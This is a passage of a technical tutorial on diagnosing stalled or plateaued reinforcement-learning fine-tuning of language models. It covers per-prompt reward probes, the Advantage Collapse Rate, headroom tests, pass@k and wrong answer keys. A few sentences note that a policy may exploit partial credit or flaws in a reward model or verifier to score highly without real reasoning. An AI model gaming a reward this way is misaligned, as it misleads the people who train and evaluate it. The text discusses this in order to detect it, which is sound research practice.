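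To separate vanishing gradients from poor exploration, Razin and colleagues built tasks in which the model chooses one label from a short list. The trainer can compute the exact gradient for an input from every label's reward and the model's probability of choosing it, so it can't miss a good answer by failing to sample it. They used three combinations of model and data: a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (small photographs), and BERT-mini, a small language model, on STS-B (pairs of sentences rated for similarity, rounded to six values).

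They created the low-spread inputs in two stages:

1. In pretraining, each input had several labels that all counted as correct, five for the image datasets and three for STS-B. The model learned to spread its probability about evenly over them.
2. In fine-tuning, only one label per input was correct. It earned a reward of 1, and every other label earned −1. For 90% of the inputs, the correct label was one of the pretraining labels. For the other 10%, it was a label the model had learned to avoid.

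On the image datasets, the model initially had about a 20% chance of labeling an input from the larger set correctly, for a mean reward of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. For an input from the smaller set, the mean reward started close to −1 and the standard deviation close to 0, because the model almost always chose a wrong label.

Fine-tuning ran for 5,000 passes through the data. Reinforcement learning easily reached a high reward on the high-spread inputs, but failed to do so on the low-spread ones in a reasonable time. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the stall worse. Poor exploration cannot explain these results, since the trainer used the exact gradient for every input it processed.

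Every low-spread input in that experiment started near the lowest possible reward, so the low starting reward may itself have contributed to the stall. In a further version, Razin and colleagues gave wrong labels on these inputs a reward of 0.5 instead of −1. The inputs now started at a reward of about 0.5, and their reward stalled in much the same way. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the starting reward, because it also shrinks the gap between right and wrong labels from 2 to 0.5, and a smaller gap means a smaller gradient. Still, the researchers deliberately produced the curve that is hardest to interpret in practice, a flat line at a middling reward when better answers are available.

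The controlled experiments show that a small gradient is enough to cause a stall. They don't rule out poor exploration as another cause in language models, where both problems occur together when good completions are rare.

### Runs on mathematics with a verifier

More recent evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiers, where a prompt's likely completions can all earn exactly 0 or all earn exactly 1. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes one of his own runs, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. The reward and loss were both 0 in about 70% of the steps, and he drafted the order to stop the run because it looked broken. He then reread the steps in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The mean reward in those steps was 0.48, and he reports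 that the model was learning steadily from them.

The two numbers also imply that the problems varied sharply in difficulty. If the remaining 30% of steps were all mixed, the average reward over the whole run was about 0.14. If every problem had the same 14% pass rate, all eight attempts would have failed only 29% of the time, and a step with several problems would have scored zero even less often. Since 70% of steps scored zero, many problems must have been almost out of the model's reach while it solved others fairly often, so the 0.14 average describes neither group.

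An earlier run of Verma's had no such mixture. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model never solved the task. It began to change once Verma switched to an easier task.

The set-up can also make every completion fail equally. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a 256-token limit cut off every completion, so all of them counted as failures. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The first run's reward log would have looked just like a stalled run's, although the policy was already close to writing answers that the verifier could mark.

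In Verma's run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy climbed quickly and then levelled off at about 94–95%. He reads this as saturation, meaning that training had reinforced nearly all the success the model was capable of and further changes to the settings would add only noise. That is plausible, but the accuracy curve alone can't establish it. A model that always solves 95% of the problems but has stalled on the other 5%, never solving them, has the same accuracy as one that solves every problem 95% of the time.

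These are one author's own runs, so they illustrate both cases without showing how common either is.

Kim and colleagues provide per-problem data on convergence. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 training questions in the MATH dataset 128 times. It solved 2,455 questions on every attempt and another 2,147 on at least 121 attempts, so the policy had at most 0.055 of reward left to gain on 61% of the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 2,147 nearly solved questions raised the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%.

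The model could still learn more from those questions. When Kim and colleagues had it continue from the opening of one of its own rare wrong solutions, training on the same questions brought the average to 44.5%. A prompt is converged only under a particular reward, so a model can have almost nothing left to gain on a question and still have room to improve at the skill behind it.

### A flat run whose cause is less clear

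Outside mathematics, *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports a stall in a 3-billion-parameter fact-checking model. The model judges whether a source document supports a claim and must return its verdict in a structured format, with the matching passages and its reasoning. The researchers first trained it with GRPO in groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict in a readable format and 0 otherwise. Over 350 steps, the mean reward rose from 0.38 to 0.41, and the model did no better than after SFT.

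The model could learn more than the binary run's flat curve suggested. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the binary reward with one that gives separate credit for format, evidence, reasoning and verdict, and kept the other settings the same, the share of readable responses rose from 72% to 100%. The model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 64.9 to 69.0.

Yuan and colleagues blame a vanishing reward spread, which they put at about 0.05 by the end of the binary run. This number is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. In a group of eight responses scored 0 or 1, one differing score produces a standard deviation of 0.33. For the average to be 0.05, all eight responses must have received the same score in at least 85% of groups. But about 28% of responses were still unreadable and so scored 0. If those failures fell at random, then even on a claim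 where the model always reached the right verdict, all eight responses would be readable only 7% of the time, so nearly every group would contain both scores.

*SEVA* is good evidence of a run that stalled at a mediocre reward, but weak evidence that equal rewards within groups were the reason. Its training log lists the lowest and highest advantages at the end as −0.05 and +0.04, whereas any mixed group of eight under GRPO contains at least one advantage of size 1 or more. The logged values may be averages of some kind. Yuan and colleagues also illustrate the collapse with a group of six zeros and two ones, but that group has a standard deviation of 0.43, which gives GRPO a strong learning signal. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.20 to 0.14 during the binary run, so the weights did change.

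### How one flat curve comes to hold both kinds of prompt

Both kinds of prompt can build up in the same run, and binary rewards make this likely. A simple model shows how. Suppose each prompt has one right completion, which earns 1, and one wrong completion, which earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the right one. The exact gradient pushes the logit of the right completion up by $p(1-p)$ and that of the wrong one down by the same amount. The probability responds to the gap between the logits with another factor of $p(1-p)$, so

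$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Progress is fastest at a pass rate of 50%. At 5% it is 28 times slower, and at 1% about 640 times slower. It slows down in the same way near the top. Five prompts that don't affect one another would develop like this:

| Pass rate at the start | After 20 units of time | After 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 96% | 98% |
| 5% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
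| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| **Average: 15%** | **57%** | **60%** |

The average pass rate climbs from 15% to 57% in the first 20 units, but only to 60% in the next 20. By then three of the prompts have converged and two are stalled, and none has a pass rate near the average. Under exact gradients, the prompt that started at 1% would reach a pass rate of 50% after about 54 units, causing a late jump in the curve. The prompt that started at 0.1% would take about 506 units.

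Real training departs from this model, since GRPO's normalisation speeds up progress somewhat at both ends and prompts share weights.

Verma describes the same sorting in his mathematics runs. Problems the model learns to solve reliably stop producing mixed groups, the hardest problems never produce them, and the set of problems that still provide a training signal shrinks at both the easy and hard ends. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *COPO* that the loss of signal tends to get worse as training goes on, and that for small models, most prompts have no correct attempts.

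The exact gradient for a prompt always raises that prompt's mean reward or leaves it unchanged. Most prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong were therefore that way from the start, and training has not improved them. Others may join them when updates for different prompts lower their pass rates. The policy's pass rates before training are thus a good guide to which prompts are at risk of stalling.

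Reward models seldom give two completions exactly the same score, and their scores have no fixed ceiling at 1, so stalled and converged prompts are harder to identify. Prompts should still sort into these two groups, because a completion's influence on the policy update depends on its probability whatever the reward. There is less direct evidence for this, however. The GRUE experiments used text-matching metrics and a sentiment classifier as rewards, and Razin and colleagues list the lack of rewards learned from human feedback as a limitation. The closest evidence for RLHF itself is the correlation between reward variance and reward gain in the 2025 paper by Razin, Wang and colleagues.

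## First measurement: the mean and spread of reward for each prompt

A flat reward curve can average solved and unsolved prompts, so the first step in diagnosing it is to measure each prompt separately. This involves sampling many completions of each prompt, scoring them, and recording the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. It requires no extra training or human judgement. The results show which prompts still supply a learning signal and, if the reward comes from a verifier, whether the others are solved or unsolved.

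### Running the probe

Before training starts, pick a *probe set*, a fixed list of prompts drawn at random from the training data. With 1,000 prompts, any share of the set (say, the share the policy never solves) has a margin of error of at most about three percentage points. At each checkpoint:

1. Sample the same number of completions for every prompt, using the temperature, length limit and prompt template from training.
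2. Score them with the training reward.
3. Record each prompt's mean reward and reward standard deviation.
4. Plot one point per prompt, with the mean on the horizontal axis and the standard deviation on the vertical axis.

A training log contains rewards for thousands of groups, but it can't replace the probe because its prompts change from step to step and the trainer may have selected them for the spread of their rewards. For example, a common method called dynamic sampling discards groups whose rewards are all equal and draws replacements, so rewards nearly always vary within the groups used for the update, no matter how many prompts have stalled.

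The sampling settings have to match those used in training because they change the result. He et al. found that the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 46% at a temperature of 0.1 to 8% at a temperature of 1.0. Evaluations often use a low temperature, which would produce equal rewards on prompts whose rewards still vary in training. The length limit also matters. In Verma's first Countdown run, it cut off every answer.

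With a verifier, the pass rate fixes the standard deviation, so every point lies on a half-circle that peaks at 0.5, and a histogram of pass rates would contain the same information. A graded reward between 0 and 1 can put points anywhere on or under this arc. Prompts whose completions all score poorly are at the bottom left, and those whose completions all score well are at the bottom right. Only a graded reward can put points at the bottom centre, because with a verifier a middling mean always comes with a wide spread. If a verifier run is flat at a middling average and most of its groups have no spread, its prompts must be a mixture of solved and unsolved ones.

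Repeating the probe shows how the rewards for each prompt are changing. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt whose pass rate rises from 5% to 20% with one whose pass rate rises from 55% to 92%. For groups of eight, the chance of identical rewards falls from 66% to 17% on the first prompt and rises from 1% to 51% on the second. The policy has improved on both, but only the first prompt now gives it more to learn from than before. An increase in zero-variance groups can therefore be a sign that the policy is improving.

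### Putting rewards on one scale

Reward models, unlike verifiers, don't share a scale, so the standard deviation on a prompt has to be judged against how much that model's scores usually vary. A standard deviation of 0.05 means clear differences between responses if scores usually vary by 0.1, but 0.5 means small differences if they usually vary by 5.

One way to set the scale is to score the reference model's completions for the whole probe set before training, compute the mean and standard deviation of all those scores together, then subtract that mean from every later score and divide by that standard deviation. Both constants have to stay fixed for the whole run. Recomputing them at each checkpoint could hide a collapse, because if the spread of all the scores halved, the rescaled spread would not change. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation, as GRPO does, hides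 even more, because every group with any real difference in reward ends up with a spread of 1. The probe should use the rewards from before this step, not the advantages.

Some rewards are the sum of several parts. In Verma's Countdown runs, the reward combined correctness with format and had a maximum of about 3, so a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of that spread might come from formatting, on a prompt where every answer is wrong. Recording each part separately shows where the spread comes from.

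For runs with a KL penalty, it's worth recording the penalised reward as well as the raw reward, because the spread of the penalised reward is what limits the gradient.

### How many completions a prompt needs

Suppose the policy makes $G$ independent attempts at a prompt with pass rate $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group is unanimous with probability

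$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The share of unanimous groups can change a great deal with group size alone, so shares from runs with different group sizes are not comparable. Probes are comparable if they all use the same number of completions per prompt.

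Eight failures are weak evidence that a prompt is out of reach. The usual 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which eight failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^8=0.05$ gives 31%. With 64 failures, the bound drops to 4.6%. By the same calculation, eight successes are compatible with a pass rate as low as 69%, and 64 successes with 95.4%. For $n$ failures the bound is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

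A measured pass rate of exactly zero is also a poor estimate. Ellison and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to the count, so the estimated pass rate for $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Four failures in four attempts then give an estimate of 10%, and the predicted chance that all eight attempts in a group fail drops from 100% to 43%. They use these estimates to choose training prompts, and their method reached lower accuracy without the correction.

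The probe can start with eight completions per prompt and draw another 56, for a total of 64, only for prompts whose first eight rewards were identical. For 1,000 prompts, the first round takes 8,000 completions. That is about as many as four training steps in *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which sampled eight completions for each of 256 prompts per step. If all 1,000 prompts had a pass rate of 5%, about 663 would have no passing completion among the first eight, but only about 38 of those would still have none after all 64.

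For graded rewards, the estimated standard deviation has a sampling error of about 27% with eight completions and 9% with 64, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The error can be much larger for stalled prompts, because a rare good completion may account for nearly all of the spread. In the four-completion example, that completion had a probability of 0.001, so about 94% of samples of 64 completions would miss it and give a standard deviation of zero.

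### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues made the share of zero-variance groups into a metric, the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR). For a batch of $N$ groups, with $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the rewards in group $j$,

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\sigma_j<\tau].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$, typically $10^{-6}$, allows for rounding error. An ACR of 0.4 means that 40% of the groups give no reward signal. GRPO already computes the standard deviations, so the metric adds almost no computation. Other papers report the share of groups whose rewards vary, which Liang and colleagues call the non-trivial ratio and Ellison and colleagues call the live rate.

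To test whether ACR predicts the outcome of a run, He and colleagues trained models in 245 configurations, combining five model sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven difficulty levels of training problem, and seven group sizes. They averaged ACR over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The correlation was −0.785, so early ACR accounts for 61.7% of the variation in final accuracy. Their fitted line predicts an accuracy of 51.4% at an ACR of zero, and about three percentage points less for every 0.1 increase in ACR.

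This is a strong relationship for a number available by step 100 of a 500-step run. But each of the three factors varied in the experiments can affect ACR and accuracy separately. Larger models tend to be better at mathematics before reinforcement learning begins. The difficulty of the training problems affects both how many groups are unanimous and what the model can learn. Larger groups are less often unanimous and give the optimiser more completions per step.

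The main results in the same paper suggest that model size matters a great deal. With the same group size and training problems, plain GRPO had an average ACR of 0.45 and a final MATH-500 accuracy of 24.6% on the smallest model, compared with 0.28 and 72.5% on the largest. The fitted line predicts an accuracy gap of about 5 points from the 0.17 difference in ACR, although these ACR values aren't limited to the first 100 steps. The actual gap was 48 points, and the two models were already 62 points apart before reinforcement learning.

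ACR also failed to track accuracy when only the temperature varied. It kept falling as the temperature rose to 1.0, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5, and He and colleagues describe a low ACR as "necessary but not sufficient". Correlations within each model size would be a better test than the pooled correlation. For now, ACR is most useful for comparing runs that share a model, a group size and a temperature. AVSPO, the remedy published with ACR, lowered ACR and raised accuracy on the same model, but it also changes the update rule, so the gain doesn't validate ACR as a predictor.

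### Separating all-wrong from all-correct groups

ACR counts solved and unsolved prompts together, which is a more basic problem for diagnosing a flat curve. For plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, He and colleagues report that every answer was wrong in 24.8% of groups and every answer was correct in 15.2%, averaged over five runs. These shares add up to the model's ACR of 0.40. If all-wrong groups fell from 30% to 15% while all-correct groups rose from 10% to 25%, ACR would stay at 0.40 even though the policy had improved a great deal.

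Verma recommends logging the two shares separately from the start, alongside the mean reward, the reward standard deviation and the total zero-variance share. He notes that the split shows whether the task should become easier or harder. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, all-correct groups rose from 6.3% in the first 50 steps to 21.9% in the last 50. Without the split, a reader of the log might mistake that increase for a growing stall. *SCOPE-RL* treats the two cases as separate training problems, "before success" and "after success".

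The two shares still don't distinguish a group with one success in eight from a group with four. Liang and colleagues therefore also track groups with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7, which for groups of eight means three to five successes. In their experiments, dynamic sampling produced the highest share of mixed groups, but fewer of them fell in this middle range. On a 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling finished with an average score of 45.6, barely above plain GRPO's 45.2, after generating about twice as many completions. A high share of mixed groups doesn't guarantee better training, so the full histogram of pass rates is worth keeping.

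A column labelled "reward standard deviation" in a training log may be the standard deviation over the whole batch or the average of the standard deviations within each prompt. Running the logging code on the batch described earlier, with two prompts always right and two always wrong, shows which one it is. The result is 0.5 if the trainer pools the batch and 0 if it averages within prompts. If the trainer doesn't log the shares of all-wrong and all-correct prompts, a few lines of code can compute them from the stored rewards and prompt identifiers.

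Reward models need a different threshold. Their scores are almost never equal to six decimal places, so ACR stays near zero even when all the completions for a prompt score within 0.001 of one another. A threshold tied to the fixed scale, such as 5% of the reference spread, would catch these near-ties. But a reward model has no pass mark, so it would still be unclear whether the completions in a near-tie are good or poor.

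### Three runs with a mean reward of 0.62

Three invented runs each have 1,000 probe prompts and a flat mean reward of 0.62. Runs A and B use a verifier, and run C uses a reward model with scores scaled to between 0 and 1.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 always right, 260 always wrong, 240 right half the time | All right 62% of the time | Every completion scores close to 0.62 |
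| Mean reward | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation of all rewards pooled | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.005 |
| Average within-prompt standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.485 | 0.005 |
| ACR for groups of eight | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0 |

The mean and the pooled standard deviation can't distinguish run A from run B. The per-prompt figures separate them at once.

In run A, the policy has converged on 500 prompts, assuming the verifier is sound. The remaining 0.38 of possible reward consists of 0.26 on the prompts it never solves and 0.12 on those it solves half the time. The probe can't show whether the 260 failures are true stalls or the result of impossible problems and wrong answer keys. A vanishing gradient doesn't explain why the 240 mixed prompts aren't improving, since their rewards vary as much as a verifier allows. A second probe at a later checkpoint might show that gains on some of them are cancelling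 losses on others.

In run B, about 98% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so equal rewards are not the cause of the flat curve. The learning rate and the KL penalty are the first things to check. The verifier could also be faulty. If it passed 62% of answers at random, it would produce the same figures, but the policy could not learn from its rewards which answers are right.

Run C is the hardest to interpret, because convergence, a stall and an insensitive reward would all produce the same plot. ACR is zero because the scores are never exactly equal, and GRPO's normalisation would make the logged advantages look healthy too. The probe shows that the rewards barely differ, but not how much the reward could still rise or whether the reward model can recognise a better completion.

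### Why the zero-variance share cannot diagnose a plateau

Verma's rule is that a run has collapsed if most of its groups have zero variance, whatever the average reward. These groups do give no reward signal, but the rule gives the wrong diagnosis when every answer in them is correct, because the policy has then converged. Even at a pass rate of 95% on every problem, 66% of groups of eight would contain only correct answers. With groups of that size, the rule would therefore classify Verma's own GSM8K run, which levelled off near 95%, as collapsed rather than saturated. The log he recommends lists all-correct groups separately, which prevents this mistake.

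A majority of zero-variance groups doesn't prove that learning has stopped, either. Verma reports that his 32-billion-parameter model kept learning even though most steps had zero reward. Such majorities also appear in ordinary baseline runs. When Ellison and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, 54% of groups were unanimous on mathematics and 63% on logic puzzles. Progress depends on how many mixed groups remain in each batch and which prompts they come from.

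A flat reward in a run whose groups still vary doesn't show that the model has saturated. In Run B, every group is likely to vary, yet 0.38 of the reward is still available. For verifier runs, the shares of all-wrong, all-correct and mixed groups are a better guide. A plateau with mostly all-correct groups suggests convergence, and one with mostly all-wrong groups suggests a stall or a broken set-up. If most groups are mixed, something other than the reward spread probably explains the plateau.

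### A flat mean while quality improves

Comparing probes from different checkpoints works only if a given score always stands for the same quality. *Stable-Layers* (Rowles, Boss and colleagues, 2026) describes a run where this may not have been true. The run used a version of GRPO to train an image model that splits a picture into editable layers, with a vision-language model as the judge. The mean reward rose from about 0.70 to 0.83 in the first 100 steps and then stayed flat, but automatic quality measures on 480 held-out images kept improving.

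In two comparison runs, quality was still changing after step 100, mostly for the better, though the paper doesn't show their reward curves. In the first, a quality score for the background layer rose from 0.598 at step 120 to 0.637 at step 200, while the average number of blank or hazy layers per image fell from 0.50 to 0.40. In the second, background quality rose from 0.573 to 0.738 over the same steps, but the number of blank or hazy layers also rose, from 0.245 to 0.335.

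The judge's scoring method is the likelier reason for the flat mean. The judge first rates each candidate alone, then compares the whole group and scores each candidate again relative to the others. Training uses this second score, so a 0.83 late in training partly reflects comparison with stronger candidates than a 0.83 at step 100. The second score isn't purely relative, because the judge is also given the first ratings. Rowles and colleagues instead argue that a flat mean is to be expected, because GRPO needs only differences within a group, and all the candidates in a group can improve together. But if the scores measured absolute quality, the mean would rise as the candidates improved.

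The judge's instructions also require it to spread the scores out, so some of the spread within a group may come from the instructions rather than from differences in quality. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation of such scores is safe to compare across checkpoints. A probe for this kind of run could use the first-round ratings instead. It could also compare completions from an early and a late checkpoint in the same group. The later ones should score higher if the policy has improved.

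## Second measurement: do better answers exist?

A low mean reward does not prove that a prompt has stalled. The problem may be unsolvable, its answer key may be wrong, or even excellent answers may score low. On most GRUE datasets, for example, a good answer worded differently from the reference text would score well below 1. Calling a prompt stalled requires evidence of headroom, meaning completions that score higher under the reward used in training.

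A reward near zero can also be the start of a successful run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model learning to write programs in Dafny, a language that checks proofs of a program's correctness. The model's average validation reward rose from 0.022 before reinforcement learning to 0.539 at the final checkpoint, where its training reward was 0.752. The reward gave partial credit in stages, so some of the rise may come from the model exploiting that partial credit.

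### Why the policy's best sample says little

The cheapest test is to sample $N$ completions from the policy and look at the best one. If it scores far above the mean, better answers exist and the policy can already write them. If it doesn't, the result is weak evidence, because a small reward spread limits how good the best sample can look. For $N$ independent samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le N} r(x,y_i)\Big]-V(x)\;\le\; s(x)\,\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}.$$

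The limit goes back to Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*. *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (2020) restates it in this form.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a short proof. Line up the policy's possible rewards from lowest to highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the reward at position $u$, so that $Q(0.5)$ is the median. A single sample lands at a uniformly random position, while the best of $N$ lands at $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near the top. The expected gain is therefore

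$$\int_0^1 \big(Q(u)-V(x)\big)\big(Nu^{N-1}-1\big)\,du.$$

This is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The first is $s(x)$, and the second works out to $(N-1)/\sqrt{2N-1}$.

For 64 samples the multiplier is 5.6, so with a standard deviation of 0.022, as in the stalled four-completion example, the best of 64 can beat the mean by at most 0.12 on average. The actual expected gain there is about 0.04, although 0.70 is available. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the limit drops to $s(x)\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or 0.06.

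The limit assumes independent samples. Showing the policy its earlier attempts and asking for a different approach each time makes the samples dependent. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, show that for dependent samples with the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier rises to $\sqrt{N-1}$, which gives 0.17 here. Neither limit applies if the request also changes the mean or the spread, so this method is worth trying.

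Raising the temperature also produces more varied samples, but some of that variety comes from mistakes. In *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The share of training prompts with only correct responses fell from 74.8% at a temperature of 1.0 to 34.8% at 1.2.

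### Outside sources of better completions

Because the policy's own samples can miss the headroom, the test needs completions from elsewhere.

| Source | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Almost nothing if the dataset has them | They may be wrong, mediocre, or written in a style that scores poorly |
| An SFT model | A fine-tuning run and a set of good examples | It inherits the faults of its examples and may be too weak for hard problems |
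| A stronger model | A charge for each completion | It may fail as well, or score highly for its style alone |
| Human writers | Hours of skilled work | Their quality varies, and good writing may still earn a low reward |
| Partial solutions given as hints | Worked solutions for the chosen prompts | A long hint may give the answer away |

Razin and colleagues ran a headroom test of this kind when they compared PPO with SFT on GRUE, but they measured the gain on the same inputs they had used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on some prompts and scoring it on others would show whether it can write better answers without having seen them.

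If any other model does better on the same task, even a smaller one, that is evidence that better answers exist. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The agent's reward levelled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Verma's model was larger than Search-R1, so he had good reason to believe that a higher reward was possible.

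Failure by a stronger model is harder to interpret. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built programming puzzles from the factory game Manufactoria, using a programming language they had invented. Of the four models they compared, only GPT-5 had more than trivial success on the medium puzzles, and none solved the hard ones. That failure doesn't show whether the hard puzzles are impossible or just too difficult for those models.

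To test the policy itself, one can give it the first half of a worked solution as a hint, let it write the rest, and score the result. If it now passes, the opening was the obstacle, and shorter hints can locate the difficult step more precisely. If the hint stops just before the answer, a pass shows only that the policy can write the last line.

One way to combine the sources is to keep the highest-scoring completion for each prompt. With a learned reward, someone should read these completions before taking their scores as evidence that better answers exist, since a completion may score highest by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

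### A worked estimate for 50 prompts

Take a reward-model run in which every completion scores close to 0.62, like run C in the previous section. Draw 50 of its prompts at random and get one answer to each from a stronger model. Score those answers with the training reward, and subtract the policy's mean reward for the same prompt. The 50 differences might look like this, with invented numbers:

| The stronger model's answer | Prompts | Average difference |
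|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 above the policy's mean | 31 | +0.26 |
| Within 0.05 of it | 12 | +0.02 |
| More than 0.05 below it | 7 | −0.10 |

The average difference over all 50 prompts is 0.15. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, the standard error is $0.17/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.20. Clear headroom appears on 62% of the prompts, with an interval of 48% to 74%, so this run has not converged, even if its reward curve is flat.

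Sampling more completions from the policy would hardly narrow these intervals, because its scores barely vary, so its means are already precise. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, and halving it would take 200 prompts.

The 31 large differences are lower bounds on the headroom for those prompts, since even better answers may exist. The 12 near-ties could mean that the policy has converged or that the reward model can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. In the last row, either the stronger model wrote worse answers or the reward model underrated good ones, so a person should read the answers to all seven prompts.

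### Wrong answer keys and unsolvable problems

With a verifier, this measurement checks whether a sound solution can pass. If the verifier runs a program against tests, scoring the dataset's reference program is useful because a correct program that fails exposes a faulty test. If the verifier compares a final answer with a key, scoring the reference answer can reveal only formatting faults, such as a fraction the verifier fails to recognise, because the key matches itself even when it is wrong.

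Finding errors in an answer key requires solvers who have not seen it. If several independent solutions agree with one another but not with the key, the key is probably wrong, though the solvers may share a mistake. If no two solutions agree, the problem may be hard, ambiguous or missing information, and a person has to read it.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists three usual causes of plateaus: prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible for the number of completions sampled, and faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. It adds that small verifier errors can dominate the remaining signal near saturation.

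As the policy improves, faulty labels account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys. When the policy fails 500 problems, those 20 make up 4% of the failures. When it fails only 40, they may make up half. Late in a successful run, researchers should therefore check the labels on prompts where every answer was marked wrong before spending money on making the model solve them.

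The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training with a noisy verifier improves accuracy only if the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. When this condition holds, verifier errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. A prompt with a wrong answer key, considered individually, violates the condition because the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one. Such a prompt looks stalled until the policy happens to produce the key's wrong answer, after which training reinforces that answer.

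### Sampling hundreds of times

On verifiable tasks, brute force can partly replace outside help. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right, which for a prompt with pass rate $p$ is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A pass rate of 0.1% gives a pass@8 of 0.8%, a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Drawing 1,024 samples for each of 50 prompts takes 51,200 completions, the same number as 25 training steps with 256 prompts per step and eight completions per prompt.

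*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. It found that the base models already produced correct outputs at $k$ = 128 or 1,024.

Training can make solutions that appear only at large $k$ even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes "boundary prompts", which the base model can solve with repeated sampling but usually not within a group of the size used in training. In its study of 3,000 prompts, the model no longer solved some of these boundary prompts after ordinary GRPO. The large-sample test should therefore include the model from the start of the run as well as the current checkpoint. If only the earlier model solves a problem, the problem has headroom and training has moved the policy away from its solutions.

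Hundreds of failed samples do not prove that a problem is out of reach. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. The SFT model did not solve 43 of the 300 test problems (a total inferred from the paper's percentages) within 256 samples. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 of those 43 and failed on only one problem that the SFT model had solved. Neither model solved the remaining 10, and pass@k alone can't show whether those problems are hard or faulty.

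Successes at large $k$ also need checking, because they may be lucky guesses. Random guessing among the whole numbers from 0 to 999 is right 0.1% of the time, so it too has a pass@1024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection for numerical answers and proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. This helps exclude lucky guesses, but a high τ would also exclude the rare real solutions that matter for diagnosing a stall.

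Reading the successful completions is a better check for this purpose, because a lucky guess shows that the verifier can give a reward on the prompt but not that the policy has a method worth reinforcing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct.

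### Long plateaus that ended

Some runs have stayed near zero reward for hundreds of steps and then improved abruptly. Sun and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 742 Manufactoria puzzles, in which the model must build a factory that recognises a given colour pattern. The starting model solved none of the puzzles in this family within 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

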